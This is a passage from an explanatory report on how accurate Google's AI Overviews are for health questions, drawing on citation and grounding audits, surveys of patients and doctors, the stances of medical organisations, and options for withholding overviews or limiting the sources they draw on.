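Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited only 44.4% of the first five ordinary results for the same question, although overviews with links had an average of 8.5 links each. The mix of publishers also differed. Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the overview citations, and the NHS supplied 3.1% and 1.5%. WebMD, a commercial health site, had a larger share of the citations (2.0%) than of the ordinary results (1.4%). The US National Institutes of Health had the largest share of both, at about 12%.

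The researchers then scored each page on six signs of credibility, such as whether it disclosed its funding. Ordinary results scored higher than cited pages on four signs and tied with them on the other two. The differences were small. The largest was in having a qualified author or an institutional publisher, which 64% of ordinary results had, compared with 59% of cited pages.

Agnoli and colleagues contrast this with the finding by Xu and colleagues that overviews cite more credible sites than the first page of results contains. The findings mostly agree when the comparison is the same. Xu and colleagues found a clear advantage for overviews only against the whole first page, which includes many links to social media. Against the top five results, the comparison Agnoli and colleagues made, the ordinary links scored very slightly higher (0.740 to 0.734 on a scale from 0 to 1). Both audits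 therefore suggest that overviews cite better pages than the first page offers as a whole, but marginally worse ones than the top results.

Neither comparison handles video well. Agnoli and colleagues excluded video links because videos have no page text to score, yet eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* (2026) reports that YouTube was the most cited site in an analysis of over 50,000 health searches.

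### Whether the links support the answer

Agnoli and colleagues measured grounding by treating each paragraph or bullet point, along with the links Google attached to it, as one statement. They could check only about half of the 24,060 statements. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no link, and the rest were headings, conversational text or statements whose linked pages the software couldn't read.

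A classifier called HallOumi compared each checkable statement with its linked sources and classified 47.1% as supported. The researchers checked 100 statements by hand and found the classifier too strict. It had accepted 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported and 9.1% of those they considered unsupported. Correcting for both error rates raises the estimated share of supported statements to about 56.7%. Because the correction rests on only 100 statements, the true figure could plausibly be from 45% to 69%.

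In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the pages linked to that advice included it.

Xu and colleagues got a much better result for health, finding support for 94.8% of claims. Their sample was small, at 74 health overviews, and came from trending searches, which are generally simpler than HealthBench questions. They also applied an easier test, accepting a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the links attached to the statement itself. An overview that put the right links in the wrong places could therefore do well on the easier test and badly on the stricter one. The stricter test is the relevant one for a reader who clicks the link beside a sentence to check it, but the easier test is a fairer way to judge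 whether Google's system invents things.

In the September audit, 9.4% of overviews had no links. The rate was 17.6% for high-risk questions and 6.4% for low-risk ones. Question length accounts for much of this difference, since the questions that produced unlinked overviews averaged 74 words, against 41 for the others. Among the shorter single-message questions, the gap was smaller, with rates of 7.5% for high-risk questions and 4.3% for low-risk ones.

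### Why better grounding did not mean better answers

How well an overview's statements were supported had no relationship with its score for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews with no links scored 40.4% and those with links scored 39.2%, a difference well within chance. Among the shorter questions, there was a very weak relationship between support and score (0.06).

Agnoli and colleagues suggest three explanations, which could all be partly true. The web pages may be out of date or out of line with medical consensus, so that sticking to them doesn't help. Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training and make little use of the pages it retrieves. Or it may write the answer first and look for matching links afterwards, so that readers can learn little from the links about where the answer came from. Researchers would have to compare overviews with what Gemini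 writes without search results to tell these explanations apart, and they haven't done so.

Google calls its links "corroboration", which fits the third explanation, but it also says it generates the response from the search results, a claim nobody outside the company can check.

The way the researchers measured grounding and answer quality may explain much of the result. Overviews lost most of their points for omissions, but a grounding check only covers what they included, so an overview could have support for every sentence and still omit a warning that a physician wanted. The grounding rate for a single overview is also imprecise because it rests on about four checkable statements on average, and imprecise measurements can hide a real relationship. The finding is good evidence that a high grounding rate doesn't identify a good health answer, but weaker evidence that retrieval contributes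 nothing to accuracy.

A test outside health suggests a similar pattern. For The New York Times, the AI company Oumi checked 4,326 Google searches using a standard set of factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer Gemini model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not confirm rose from 37% to 56%. Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes".

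Oumi presented the study less favourably than The Decoder did. The 50% figure in Webb (2026), *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, must include many correct answers that readers couldn't verify, since no more than 15% of the answers were wrong. The improvement to 91% is encouraging for health but hard to apply, because the questions each have one short right answer, while the most common fault in health overviews is leaving out the second half of a longer answer.

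### Disagreements with featured snippets

Hu and colleagues compared 322 pairs of overviews and featured snippets and found that about a third were inconsistent, though most of the disagreements were mild. Only 1.8% of the pairs were flat contradictions, such as one box calling a food safe in pregnancy and the other calling it unsafe. In 18.7% the numbers didn't match, and 11.8% differed in some other way, for instance in the conditions they attached or how serious they made a risk sound.

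Some of the numerical mismatches are unlikely to worry a parent. One overview gave a few weeks or months for baby acne to clear up, and the snippet gave a few days to a couple of weeks. The direct contradictions are more worrying. For a question about eating feta cheese in pregnancy, the overview said it could be unsafe, while the snippet listed it among safe foods. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, which can cause a miscarriage, so a pregnant woman who believed the snippet could put her pregnancy at risk.

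Disagreement was more common (40.7%) when the researchers compared only the text that Google highlights, which may be all that a hurried reader takes in. But a mismatch doesn't show whether the overview or the snippet is wrong, so this audit didn't test Google's claim, reported by Southern, that overviews are "on a par" with snippets for accuracy.

Hu and colleagues also found 157 overviews that were in the results page's code but hidden from the user. These were clearly worse than the visible ones. About 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of visible overviews, and only 31% agreed with the snippet, compared with 67%. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. At least in April 2025, Google sometimes wrote an overview before deciding not to show it, and those decisions were generally right.

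The audit also tested whether overviews echo the slant of a question, as earlier studies had found AI search engines tend to do. Hu and colleagues took 157 yes-or-no questions and wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of each, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" For 118 of the questions, all three versions produced overviews. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the slant of the question and the slant of the answer.

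This result is good for Google, but limited. The p-value was 0.08, close enough to the usual cut-off of 0.05 that the study may have missed a small effect. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" is also a weaker test than a search that states a belief, such as "I'm being spied on". The overview that Mind saw presented that belief as true.

### From scores to harm

Neither audit compared overviews with what people would have read without them. Agnoli and colleagues rated the credibility of the ordinary results but didn't score those pages with the physicians' rubrics. A Cleveland Clinic page might score above 38.2%, since it is longer and a clinician has probably reviewed it, or below, since it addresses every patient with a condition rather than one person's 31-word question. Without that comparison, the audits can show that overviews fall short of what physicians want, but not that readers would be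 better off with the links alone.

How often bad answers injure readers is even harder to measure. Some people who see a wrong claim will ignore it, some will check it with a pharmacist, and a few will act on it. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform, so independent researchers can't measure the consequences. For example, a doctor who treats someone for drug toxicity may never learn that the patient had read advice in an overview to wait two weeks for a blood test.

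## What medical and patient organisations say

In February 2026, the Canadian Medical Association warned that patients were turning to AI for health advice and getting dangerous answers, according to rdnewsNOW's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026).

A warning like this can mean that some AI answers are dangerous, which the charities' screenshots and the September audit already support. It can also mean that the tools do more harm than good overall, which neither audit could show, or that people shouldn't use AI for health at all. News coverage can easily confuse these claims. For example, CP24's *Experts divided as more people turning to AI for health advice* (2026) presented the association's survey as a warning that asking AI "can do more harm than good", which the survey didn't test.

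### Five times as likely to report harm

For the survey, the third in an annual series, the polling firm Abacus Data questioned 5,001 Canadians online between 3 and 13 November 2025. About half said they used Google's AI search results or platforms like ChatGPT for health information, but only 27% trusted AI to provide accurate information. Respondents who followed AI advice were five times as likely as those who didn't to report an adverse reaction or another negative effect on their health.

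The association's release, which Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) reprints, gives this ratio without the two percentages behind it. They could be 50% and 10%, or 5% and 1%. In an article for The Hill Times, the association reported that 23% of respondents to the previous survey had suffered negative effects after following online health advice of any kind. If that rate hadn't changed and half of the respondents followed AI advice, a ratio of five would mean that about 38% of those who followed it suffered negative effects, against 8% of those who didn't. This rough estimate mixes two surveys and assumes that everyone who used AI also did what it suggested, so the real figures could be quite different.

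The way the groups were defined may also explain part of the ratio. Suppose the question covered harm from any online advice, as the earlier one did, and that one in ten people who act on such advice report harm, whether the advice came from AI or an ordinary web page. Everyone in the AI group has acted on online advice. If only a fifth of the other respondents have, 10% of the AI group and 2% of the others will report harm. In this invented example, the ratio is five even though AI advice is no more harmful than other online advice.

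No one assigned people at random to follow or ignore AI advice. People with a long-term illness probably ask more questions and have more bad reactions, whatever they read. People without a doctor may rely on AI more and also get sicker for lack of treatment. Someone whose rash was going to spread anyway may blame the cream a chatbot suggested.

Self-reports can also miss harm. A person with liver disease who skips an appointment because an overview reassured them has no harm to report until symptoms appear, and even then may not connect it to the overview. The true effect of AI advice could therefore be smaller or larger than the survey suggests. The survey also counted both overviews and chatbots as AI, so its results can't be used to tell their effects apart.

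The survey's online sample is a lesser problem. The release gives a margin of error of 1.38 percentage points for a random sample of the same size, while the Canadian Press story on rdnewsNOW says no margin can apply because online surveys aren't random samples. People who answer online surveys may well use AI more than other Canadians, but this would distort the comparison between users and non-users less than the estimate of how many people use AI.

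A similar British survey had more favourable results than the Canadian one. In King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*, 59% of people who had asked chatbots for health advice believed it had been good for their physical health. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to report a bad effect, with 19% reporting one on their physical health (King's Health Partners, 2026). Both surveys could be accurate, since someone can have one bad reaction and still think that chatbots have helped overall. But neither survey can establish that chatbots caused the harms or benefits people reported.

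People made stronger claims about the Canadian figure as they repeated it. Respondents had reported harm, but the release described them as more likely to "experience harms". The association's president, Margot Burnell, then told CP24 that people who accept treatment recommended by AI have "an increased risk of adverse effects". By April, in CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds*, Burnell was applying the figure to advice from "online sources" in general and calling the outcome "self-harm", presumably a slip. A head of family medicine repeated the release's version to colleagues in the Schulich School of Medicine & Dentistry's *Chair's Message*. The survey is good evidence that a worrying number of Canadians think AI advice has hurt them, but it doesn't show that following such advice makes harm five times as likely.

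### What 97% of doctors had dealt with

The association's second survey, conducted between 6 and 13 April 2026, asked 645 practising physicians instead of patients. Of these, 97% said they had needed to step in to prevent or deal with harm after a patient followed false or misleading health information found online. The Canadian Medical Association's *Doctors report false health information* (2026) gives the breakdown in a footnote as 34% often, 45% sometimes and 18% rarely.

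Doctors are better placed than patients to recognise harm, but the question covered everything false online, "including AI". The 97% would therefore include doctors who had only dealt with vaccine rumours from Facebook, and doctors who had prevented harm by correcting a patient in time. The release gives no separate figure for AI and doesn't report how serious the harm was. It does report severity for another problem in the same survey. Of the doctors who couldn't easily share patient records, 48% had seen a patient suffer serious consequences as a result.

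The examples Burnell gave CP24 don't show how much AI contributed. In one, a patient's rash got worse after they used a steroid cream recommended online. In another, someone searching for the cause of rectal bleeding learns that it is usually haemorrhoids. That is correct, but Burnell teaches students that a first episode needs an examination to rule out a mass. Omissions like this were also the most common fault in the September audit, but ordinary web pages can have them too.

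Similar results from the United States also suggest that the 97% mainly reflects misinformation in general. In a survey of more than 1,000 American physicians, nearly all had seen patients influenced by misinformation in the past year, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *New Survey Shows Health Misinformation on the Rise* (2026). The more informative Canadian figure is probably the 34% who intervene often, though it also covers every online source.

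### Patients who can't get an appointment

The Canadian Medical Association doesn't blame patients for asking AI. Burnell says the difficulty of getting care leaves people "little choice but to turn to dubious sources". The association's *Une nouvelle étude de l'AMC* (2025) reports that 37% of Canadians in its previous survey said they had to look online because they couldn't access a doctor. The association has estimated that Canada needs nearly 23,000 more family physicians, an increase of 49%.

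In line with this diagnosis, its February release calls for better access to care, federal investment in Canadian sources of health information and protection from online harms. It doesn't call for Google to change or withdraw overviews. Burnell says that AI is "not going away" and that governments, health providers and patients should work together to make it reliable. Jen Gunter, a gynaecologist and author who spoke at the launch, also put access first, and asked why the government couldn't publish better health information itself.

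Poor access to care also leads some people elsewhere to use AI for health advice, though it isn't the main reason. In the King's College London survey, 25% of people who had asked a chatbot for health advice did so because they were waiting too long for NHS services. More did so for convenience (46%) or because they weren't sure the problem was serious enough for a GP (39%). KFF found that nearly one in five American adults who used social media for health advice did so because they had trouble getting or affording care. Similar shares had also given cost and access as reasons for using AI.

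For these people, the alternative to an AI answer may be an ordinary web page or nothing at all. A good answer is therefore more valuable to them than to someone who is about to see a doctor, but an error is also more dangerous because they have no doctor to correct it.

### What British organisations want from Google

The joint report by Marie Curie, the Patient Information Forum and Macmillan Cancer Support is much more specific about search. More than 60 organisations endorsed it, including Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and the Royal Marsden Hospital. It makes seven recommendations:

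- suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK until the accuracy and safety problems are resolved;
- agree a framework for verifying trusted health information in the UK;
- give priority to verified UK sources;
- route critical health queries to content approved by the NHS;
- show context and options for support clearly at every stage;
- warn explicitly that health summaries may be inaccurate and are not authoritative or regulated advice;
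- tell people how to find a health professional.

The call for suspension implies that the product is too dangerous to leave running in its current form, which is a stronger claim than that it gives bad answers. But the suspension would be temporary, and the report also says that AI can support better health outcomes. The other six recommendations roughly describe what the organisations would want from the summaries when they returned. The report doesn't set a test for when the problems count as resolved, so Google and the charities could disagree indefinitely about whether any new model had fixed them.

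The organisations also have interests of their own. Half of those at the roundtable reported a fall in web traffic, and 70% of those blamed AI overviews. About 10% reported fewer calls to their helplines. The Patient Information Forum runs the PIF TICK, a quality mark held by 150 organisations, and the report includes an offer of the sector's help in defining a "trusted publisher". A verification scheme could therefore bring the charities more readers and make the forum's mark more important.

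The recommendations may still be right, because the charities' lost traffic is partly a loss to patients. The report cites research by the polling company Ipsos, which found that the NHS directed only one in ten people to a patient support group, and says that most people find one by searching. If an overview ends the search early, a newly diagnosed patient may never learn that a helpline exists. The traffic figures don't show how many of the missing visitors needed more than the overview gave them.

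The Royal College of General Practitioners, which has more than 54,000 members, supports some of the same ideas in broader terms. In *Digital harms are a modern determinant of health*, its chair, Tzortziou Brown (2026), objected that many platforms now answer health questions with AI by default. The article calls for clearer standards for online health information, stronger expectations on platforms to put reliable sources first, and better public understanding of the limits of AI advice, but it doesn't call for a suspension.

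Tzortziou Brown writes that GPs increasingly see patients who have been given inaccurate or potentially harmful advice by AI tools about ordinary health concerns, but gives no numbers. The article is a comment piece that the college published alongside a formal position statement on digital harms to children. It is weaker evidence of agreed college policy on search overviews than the joint report is of the charities' position.

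### American bodies and chatbots

The American Medical Association's strictest demands concern chatbots for mental health. On 22 April 2026 it sent letters to the leaders of congressional groups on AI and digital health, according to Medical Economics. It asked Congress to make chatbots disclose that they are AI and to stop them from posing as licensed clinicians. It also asked for a ban on chatbots diagnosing or treating mental health conditions without appropriate regulatory review, according to its *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*. Extending these demands to overviews would need further argument, since an overview doesn't hold a long conversation with someone in distress or pretend to be their therapist.

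For other health questions, the American Medical Association helps patients use AI. Its *New AMA infographic helps patients safely navigate AI in healthcare* announced recommended prompts and cautions for chatbot users. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, said patients should use AI "to complement—not replace" their doctors' advice.

An older article on the association's website, *What doctors want patients to know about using AI for health tips* (Berg, 2024), does discuss Google's overviews by name. Berg interviewed two physicians about them. Margaret Lozovatsky, a paediatrician who led the association's digital health strategy, thought a summary would be very useful if readers could tell it was correct, but said they couldn't. Lozovatsky cited an answer from Google's AI that someone with a kidney stone should drink urine, probably a garbled version of advice to drink plenty of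 fluids and check that the urine is clear. Ainsley MacLean, a radiologist, called AI search quick and accurate and recommended it as a first step before seeing a professional. Both were describing the product in its first months.

ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* names ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, and says such tools aren't regulated as medical devices. ECRI chose to test only widely available chatbots and left out those built for health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. Its warning therefore applies to general-purpose chatbots but doesn't cover search overviews, and the ranking doesn't measure how many people have been injured. ECRI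 advises people to learn the tools' limits and check answers with a knowledgeable source, rather than to give up chatbots, as Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* reports.

### Using AI without giving up the doctor

None of these organisations tells patients to avoid AI for health altogether. Britain's medicines regulator takes a position close to the American Medical Association's. It advises that chatbots should not replace health professionals, according to Digital Health's *One in seven use AI chatbots instead of seeing a doctor*. Canadians seem to hold a similar view. In a Liaison Strategies poll, 46% had used AI chatbots for medical advice in the past year, but most wanted human doctors to stay responsible for diagnosis, prescriptions and decisions about care, according to CP24's *Are Canadians turning to AI for medical advice?* (2026).

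Some clinicians welcome patients who have done their own research. Maurice St. Martin, a family doctor in Sudbury, Ontario, told CP24 that such patients may be on the right track, and that when they aren't, the doctor's job is to take time to explain why. St. Martin expects people with a particular cancer to know more about it than a generalist does. This approach works well when patients bring the AI answer to an appointment, but it doesn't help those who never make an appointment because of the answer.

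Healthwatch England represents people who use health and care services. William Pett, its head of policy and research, described round-the-clock information as a significant benefit "especially for people who struggle to access the NHS", according to Newswav's *Many seek health advice from AI chatbots and social media*. Healthwatch also warned that it is becoming harder to tell helpful advice from dangerous misinformation.

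In the King's College London survey, 21% of people who had used chatbots for health advice said they had decided against seeking professional care because of a chatbot's response. Some of them presumably had minor illnesses, such as colds, and didn't need to see a GP, but others may have needed treatment. The survey did not collect data on what happened to them.

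## Withholding overviews for some health searches

The most direct safeguard is to show only the ordinary search results, without an overview. The British charities want Google to do this for every health topic in the UK until it has fixed the problems. Google has done far less, but in January 2026 it stopped showing overviews for at least two searches about liver tests.

### The liver searches

On 11 January, nine days after its first article, The Guardian reported that Google had removed the overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about liver function tests. Neither search returned an overview on the morning of 13 January, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a check since then, so it is uncertain what the two searches return now.

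Storyboard18 noted that in several cases the top search result was The Guardian's article about the misleading overviews. That article warns readers, but someone with a blood test result still needs a page that explains it.

Google told reporters that it doesn't comment on individual removals, so it hasn't explained why it chose these searches. In a statement quoted by the technology site Stuff, it said it works on "broad improvements" when overviews "miss some context", and also acts under its policies where appropriate. The removal looks much narrower than a broad improvement, because rewordings such as "lft reference range" still produced overviews, which Android Authority described as the same incorrect summaries. Google doesn't appear to have announced the results of its review of those searches.

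Google had explained the weakness of this approach in May 2024, in *AI Overviews*, a post about the product's early mistakes. It said it doesn't simply "fix" queries one by one, because it wants updates that also cover searches it hasn't seen yet. It also said it had found content that broke its policies, including potentially harmful information, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with overviews. In the September 2026 audit, about 13% of all overviews contained an error that physicians had listed in advance. The searches were very different, and Google's policies presumably target much worse content than a typical rubric does. Even so, the gap suggests that Google removes very few of the errors that worry doctors under those policies.

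The British Liver Trust, now called Liver UK, evidently doesn't think the problem is solved. In November 2026 it signed an open letter asking the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, for safety standards for AI-generated health information and proper monitoring of its effect on patients (Liver UK, 2026).

### Whether Google first planned to leave health out

In a joint report, the Patient Information Forum and its partners state, without giving a source, that Google originally planned to exclude health searches from overviews, and they ask why it reversed the decision. Accounts from May 2023, when Google announced the trial version, support a weaker claim.

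Liedtke (2023), in *Google is putting A.I. into its dominant search engine*, reported that Google was building guardrails to stop the AI from answering "sensitive questions about health", such as whether to give Tylenol to a 3-year-old, and would steer people to authoritative websites instead. The Verge, in a passage quoted by Nieman Lab, reported that health and finance were "currently set to avoid AI interference altogether". Google's launch announcement, *Supercharging Search with generative AI*, mentioned only "limiting the types of queries" that would get an AI answer.

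But Google expected from the start to answer some health questions. *A new way to search with generative AI* (Venkatachary, 2023), a longer document from the same month, described the disclaimer that would accompany "health-related queries where we do show a response". Google ruled out explicit or dangerous topics, data voids, and searches suggesting that someone was in a vulnerable situation. For self-harm searches, it would show a hotline.

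Early tests fit this account. Search Engine Land's *Test driving Google's Search Generative Experience* reported that the trial version often gave no answer to medical and financial searches. In September 2023, the marketing agency Glacial (2023) found that it answered general medical questions but not "How to give myself an enema?" Later in the trial, ZipTie's *State Of SGE*, an analysis of 500,000 searches, reported a 77% chance of getting an AI answer on a health search.

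Google was therefore more cautious about health at first, and the charities have good reason to ask what changed. The only evidence that Google excluded health searches entirely is The Verge's description, and the word "currently" suggests a temporary setting rather than a plan.

Google does not currently include health among the topics for which it says it tries to avoid showing overviews. In March 2025, Google also said in its explainer that overviews "may not appear" for current events or breaking stories. A later edition (Google, 2025) omits that sentence from its passage on when overviews appear. Google may still withhold overviews on some subjects without saying so. Xu and colleagues got overviews for 7.5% of politics searches, compared with 26.6% of health searches. However, many trending politics searches are probably just names, and such short searches rarely produce an overview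 on any subject.

### Three ways to withhold

A list of blocked searches is the simplest design, and the January removals seem to have worked much like one. Google can add a search within hours, and readers lose very few good answers. But somebody has to find the bad overview first, and the MS Society found its example by chance. Rewording the search also gets around the block. Google could extend each entry to cover paraphrases, but that would start turning the list into a classifier, because Google would have to decide whether "is ALT of 52 ok" is the same question as the one about normal ranges.

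Withholding overviews for all health searches would cover most reworded queries, since "lft reference range" is as clearly medical as the longer question. Outsiders could also easily check whether Google was following the rule. But readers would lose the answer about baby acne along with the one about pancreatic cancer. Many such answers would disappear, since 89% of healthcare keywords produced an overview in December 2025, according to figures that EMARKETER reported from BrightEdge, a search marketing company.

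An exclusion would also miss some dangerous searches because they don't look medical. "I'm being spied on" contains no medical term. A question about feta in pregnancy could be mistaken for one about food, and a person with anorexia may type the same words as anyone else looking for a diet.

The third design is a classifier, software that estimates the risk of each search and withholds the overview if the risk is above some threshold. Google already has similar systems. In AI Mode, it uses them to detect searches that suggest self-harm, and aims to show links instead of an AI answer. It has also placed automatic warning banners above results that it judged to be low-quality, irrelevant or changing quickly. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) studied these banners using 1.4 million search queries.

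A classifier can show an overview when it should withhold one, or the reverse. Software that looks for alarming words would show an overview for the liver question because it sounds routine. The same software could withhold an overview from someone searching about crushing chest pain, who needs one that tells them to call an ambulance.

Google could reduce these mistakes by checking the drafted answer as well as the search. The audit of baby care searches found that the overviews Google had written and then hidden were much worse than those it showed, so its existing checks do catch some bad answers. But many of the hidden overviews were irrelevant or propaganda, which is easier to spot than a wrong interval between blood tests. The September audit also found that a general check for factual errors misses many specific ones.

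### The price in good answers

The same audit gives a rough idea of what would be lost by withholding overviews. Physicians had named an error to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews that Agnoli and colleagues marked, and about 458 of those overviews contained such an error. Withholding all 2,065 would also remove about 1,607 overviews that didn't contain a listed error, or about 3.5 for every overview that did.

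Suppose an overview with a listed error does an average amount of harm *h*, and one without does an average amount of good *b*, both compared with what the reader would otherwise have seen. Withholding all the overviews is worthwhile if 458*h* is greater than 1,607*b*, or if *h* is more than 3.5 times *b*. Nobody has measured either quantity. A wrong drug-monitoring interval could be disastrous, while some listed errors lower a score by only a point or two. It is also easy to overestimate how much good the other 1,607 do, because many of them probably left out things that physicians wanted.

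Agnoli and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels of risk, so their figures also show what a classifier would achieve if it reproduced those levels perfectly. The counts below are worked out from their percentages:

| Overviews withheld | Number | With a listed error | Without one | Lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,065 | 458 | 1,607 | 3.5 |
| Low-risk questions | 800 | 132 | 668 | 5.1 |
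| Medium-risk questions | 958 | 251 | 707 | 2.8 |
| High-risk questions | 307 | 76 | 231 | 3.0 |
| High-risk: emergency referrals | 146 | 19 | 127 | 6.7 |
| High-risk: right depth of detail | 161 | 57 | 104 | 1.8 |

Withholding the high-risk group would remove only about a sixth of the errors, little better than withholding 307 overviews at random, which would remove about 68. A dangerous question isn't necessarily more likely to get a wrong answer, and emergencies had the lowest error rate of any type of question. Withholding works best on questions that test for the right depth of detail, but HealthBench's designers assigned that label, and Google couldn't easily recognise such a question from a typed search.

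A classifier that predicted errors directly might do better. If it withheld 80% of the overviews with a listed error and 20% of the others, it would remove about 366 bad overviews and 321 others, and the share of the remaining overviews with a listed error would fall from 22.2% to 6.7%. Everyday searches are simpler than the audit's questions, so errors are probably rarer. If only 5% of overviews had one, the same classifier would remove 40 bad overviews and 190 others out of every thousand, or nearly five others for each bad one. A system that does well on hard test questions could therefore annoy many ordinary users for a small gain in safety.

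### What the reader sees instead

Withholding an overview only helps if the reader then finds something better. The top ordinary search results are slightly more credible than the pages overviews cite, but nobody has graded them against the physicians' rubrics. They also take longer to read than an overview, and a hurried reader may see only the first one.

That first item may be a featured snippet. If snippets and overviews are about equally accurate on health, as Google maintains, replacing an overview with a snippet gains little. In the feta example, it was the snippet that listed the cheese as safe in pregnancy. An attempt to withhold quick answers to a risky question would have to cover both snippets and overviews.

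If Google withholds an overview, some readers will ask a chatbot instead. Agnoli and colleagues note that overviews scored slightly higher on accuracy than the chatbots in HealthBench's original tests, but lower on completeness than the best of them. Those chatbots were about two years older than the current Gemini, so today's may well do better on both. If Google blocked only the overview, a reader could also get a similar answer by switching to Google's AI Mode.

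Some evidence suggests that people manage well without overviews. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Without an overview, then, many people seem to open the links and feel no worse served. However, the finding isn't specific to health, and satisfied readers can still be misinformed.

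### Disabling overviews for complex or risky questions

Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to disable overviews when questions become "too complex or risky", or to have them decline to give advice and refer the reader to a doctor. Google currently rarely withholds overviews. Of the 3,610 searches in the audit, 70 returned no overview and another 59 returned an empty placeholder.

The researchers call their proposal "an easy step", but they don't say where the threshold should be. Their measure of complexity depends on the physicians' rubrics, which Google doesn't have when someone types a question. By their categories, 83% of the audit's questions were high-risk or highly complex. The share among everyday searches would be much lower, but a rule this broad could still remove most overviews on the harder health questions.

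The main objection to withholding overviews is that it takes help away from the people who most want it. Google designed overviews for complex questions that would otherwise need several searches. Someone with kidney disease who takes two other medicines may ask a long question because no single page covers their situation. If they also have no doctor, a referral helps them little.

This objection is convincing for emergencies, at least against removing the overview altogether, because the audited overviews nearly always sent people to care. It is weaker for complex questions. Overviews missed most of the available points on the most complex ones, so the help readers would lose is often poor.

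Google could also withhold part of an answer. For the liver search, it could leave out the misleading numbers, tell readers to use the range printed beside their result, and warn them that a normal result doesn't rule out liver disease. The British Liver Trust said this advice was missing.

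## Rules about which sources an overview may use

Google could also keep the overview and control which pages it draws on. The British charities want Google to prioritise verified UK sources, and Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini should prioritise academic and government sites over consumer health sites.

The mildest rule ranks trusted publishers higher but still lets an overview use any other page. Google says it already does something like this. In the November document that Schwartz reproduces, it describes its AI features as "integrated directly with Google's core Search ranking and quality systems", which give extra weight to signs of trustworthiness on health topics. Microsoft's preference is more explicit. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) says that the Copilot assistant favours credible health organisations in 50 countries, and that Microsoft's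 clinical team checks these organisations against published principles. It says this has made answers more reliable but gives no figures. Other sources apparently remain available, since Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* says the system "prioritizes" these organisations.

A stricter rule would require a medical or government source for every claim. Software would check each sentence of the draft and delete any that such a source didn't support. This should catch inventions such as the Lullaby Trust's supposed partnership with Purflo, but it could also delete sound advice, and losing a warning would make the answer worse. About a fifth of the statements in the September audit were factual claims with no link, and overviews lost most of their marks for omissions.

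Under the strictest rule, the model would answer only from an approved list of sources. The nearest test of this was outside health. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of about 670 expert-written articles and once from the open web. Experts objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers they reviewed, nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to archive articles far less often, and only for being out of date. But the archive ended in 2013, and the model declined to answer when it found nothing suitable there. A medical list would be much larger and more current, but would probably still have gaps for rare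 diseases and new drugs.

The researchers also tried adding a list of trusted sites to the model's instructions, but the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. If Google wanted a firm rule, it would probably have to filter the pages before the model received them.

### Who certifies health publishers

Under all of these rules, someone must decide which publishers to trust. The best-developed scheme for this in Britain is the PIF TICK. Publishers must meet ten criteria and pass an independent assessment every year, according to the Patient Information Forum's *About PIF TICK*. The forum's *PIF TICK Criteria at a glance* (2024) requires a named person accountable for quality, a documented production process and a record of conflicts of interest. CCLG's *PIF TICK* lists other criteria, which cover ease of use, reader feedback and measuring the information's impact. Charities,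 NHS trusts, companies and individuals can all apply, but only about 150 organisations hold the mark. A list based on it would leave out good publishers that have never applied.

The NHS's *Standard for creating health content* has similar requirements, including clinical approval, high-quality evidence and a planned review cycle. It replaced the Information Standard, an assessment scheme that has closed. Any organisation can follow the new standard, but nobody certifies that they do, so Google would have to assess publishers itself to make an approved list from it.

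Google already runs something close to an approved list on YouTube, which it owns. YouTube labels videos from credible health sources and groups them on a "health shelf" in its search results. The labels are based on principles from expert groups that Google supported but did not control. Under these principles, set out in the National Academy of Medicine's *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*, a source should be science-based, objective, transparent and accountable, and inclusive and equitable.

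Accredited hospitals, academic medical institutions and government bodies qualify for YouTube's labels without applying. Most other channels need a licensed professional, such as a doctor, nurse or psychologist, to oversee their content, and an outside company checks the licence. Drug makers, health insurers and device companies can't apply. A channel also needs more than 1,500 hours of public viewing in a year, or 1.5 million views of short videos in 90 days. This requirement measures audience size rather than accuracy, and could exclude a specialist nurse whose channel covers a rare disease.

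The British schemes are linked. The NHS consulted the Patient Information Forum on its standard, and the forum also sat on the group that adapted the credibility principles for the UK, according to YouTube. More importantly, all three schemes mainly assess the publisher and its process rather than whether a particular page is right. The National Academy of Medicine paper warns that platforms may need to assess the content as well as identify credible sources.

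### YouTube in German health overviews

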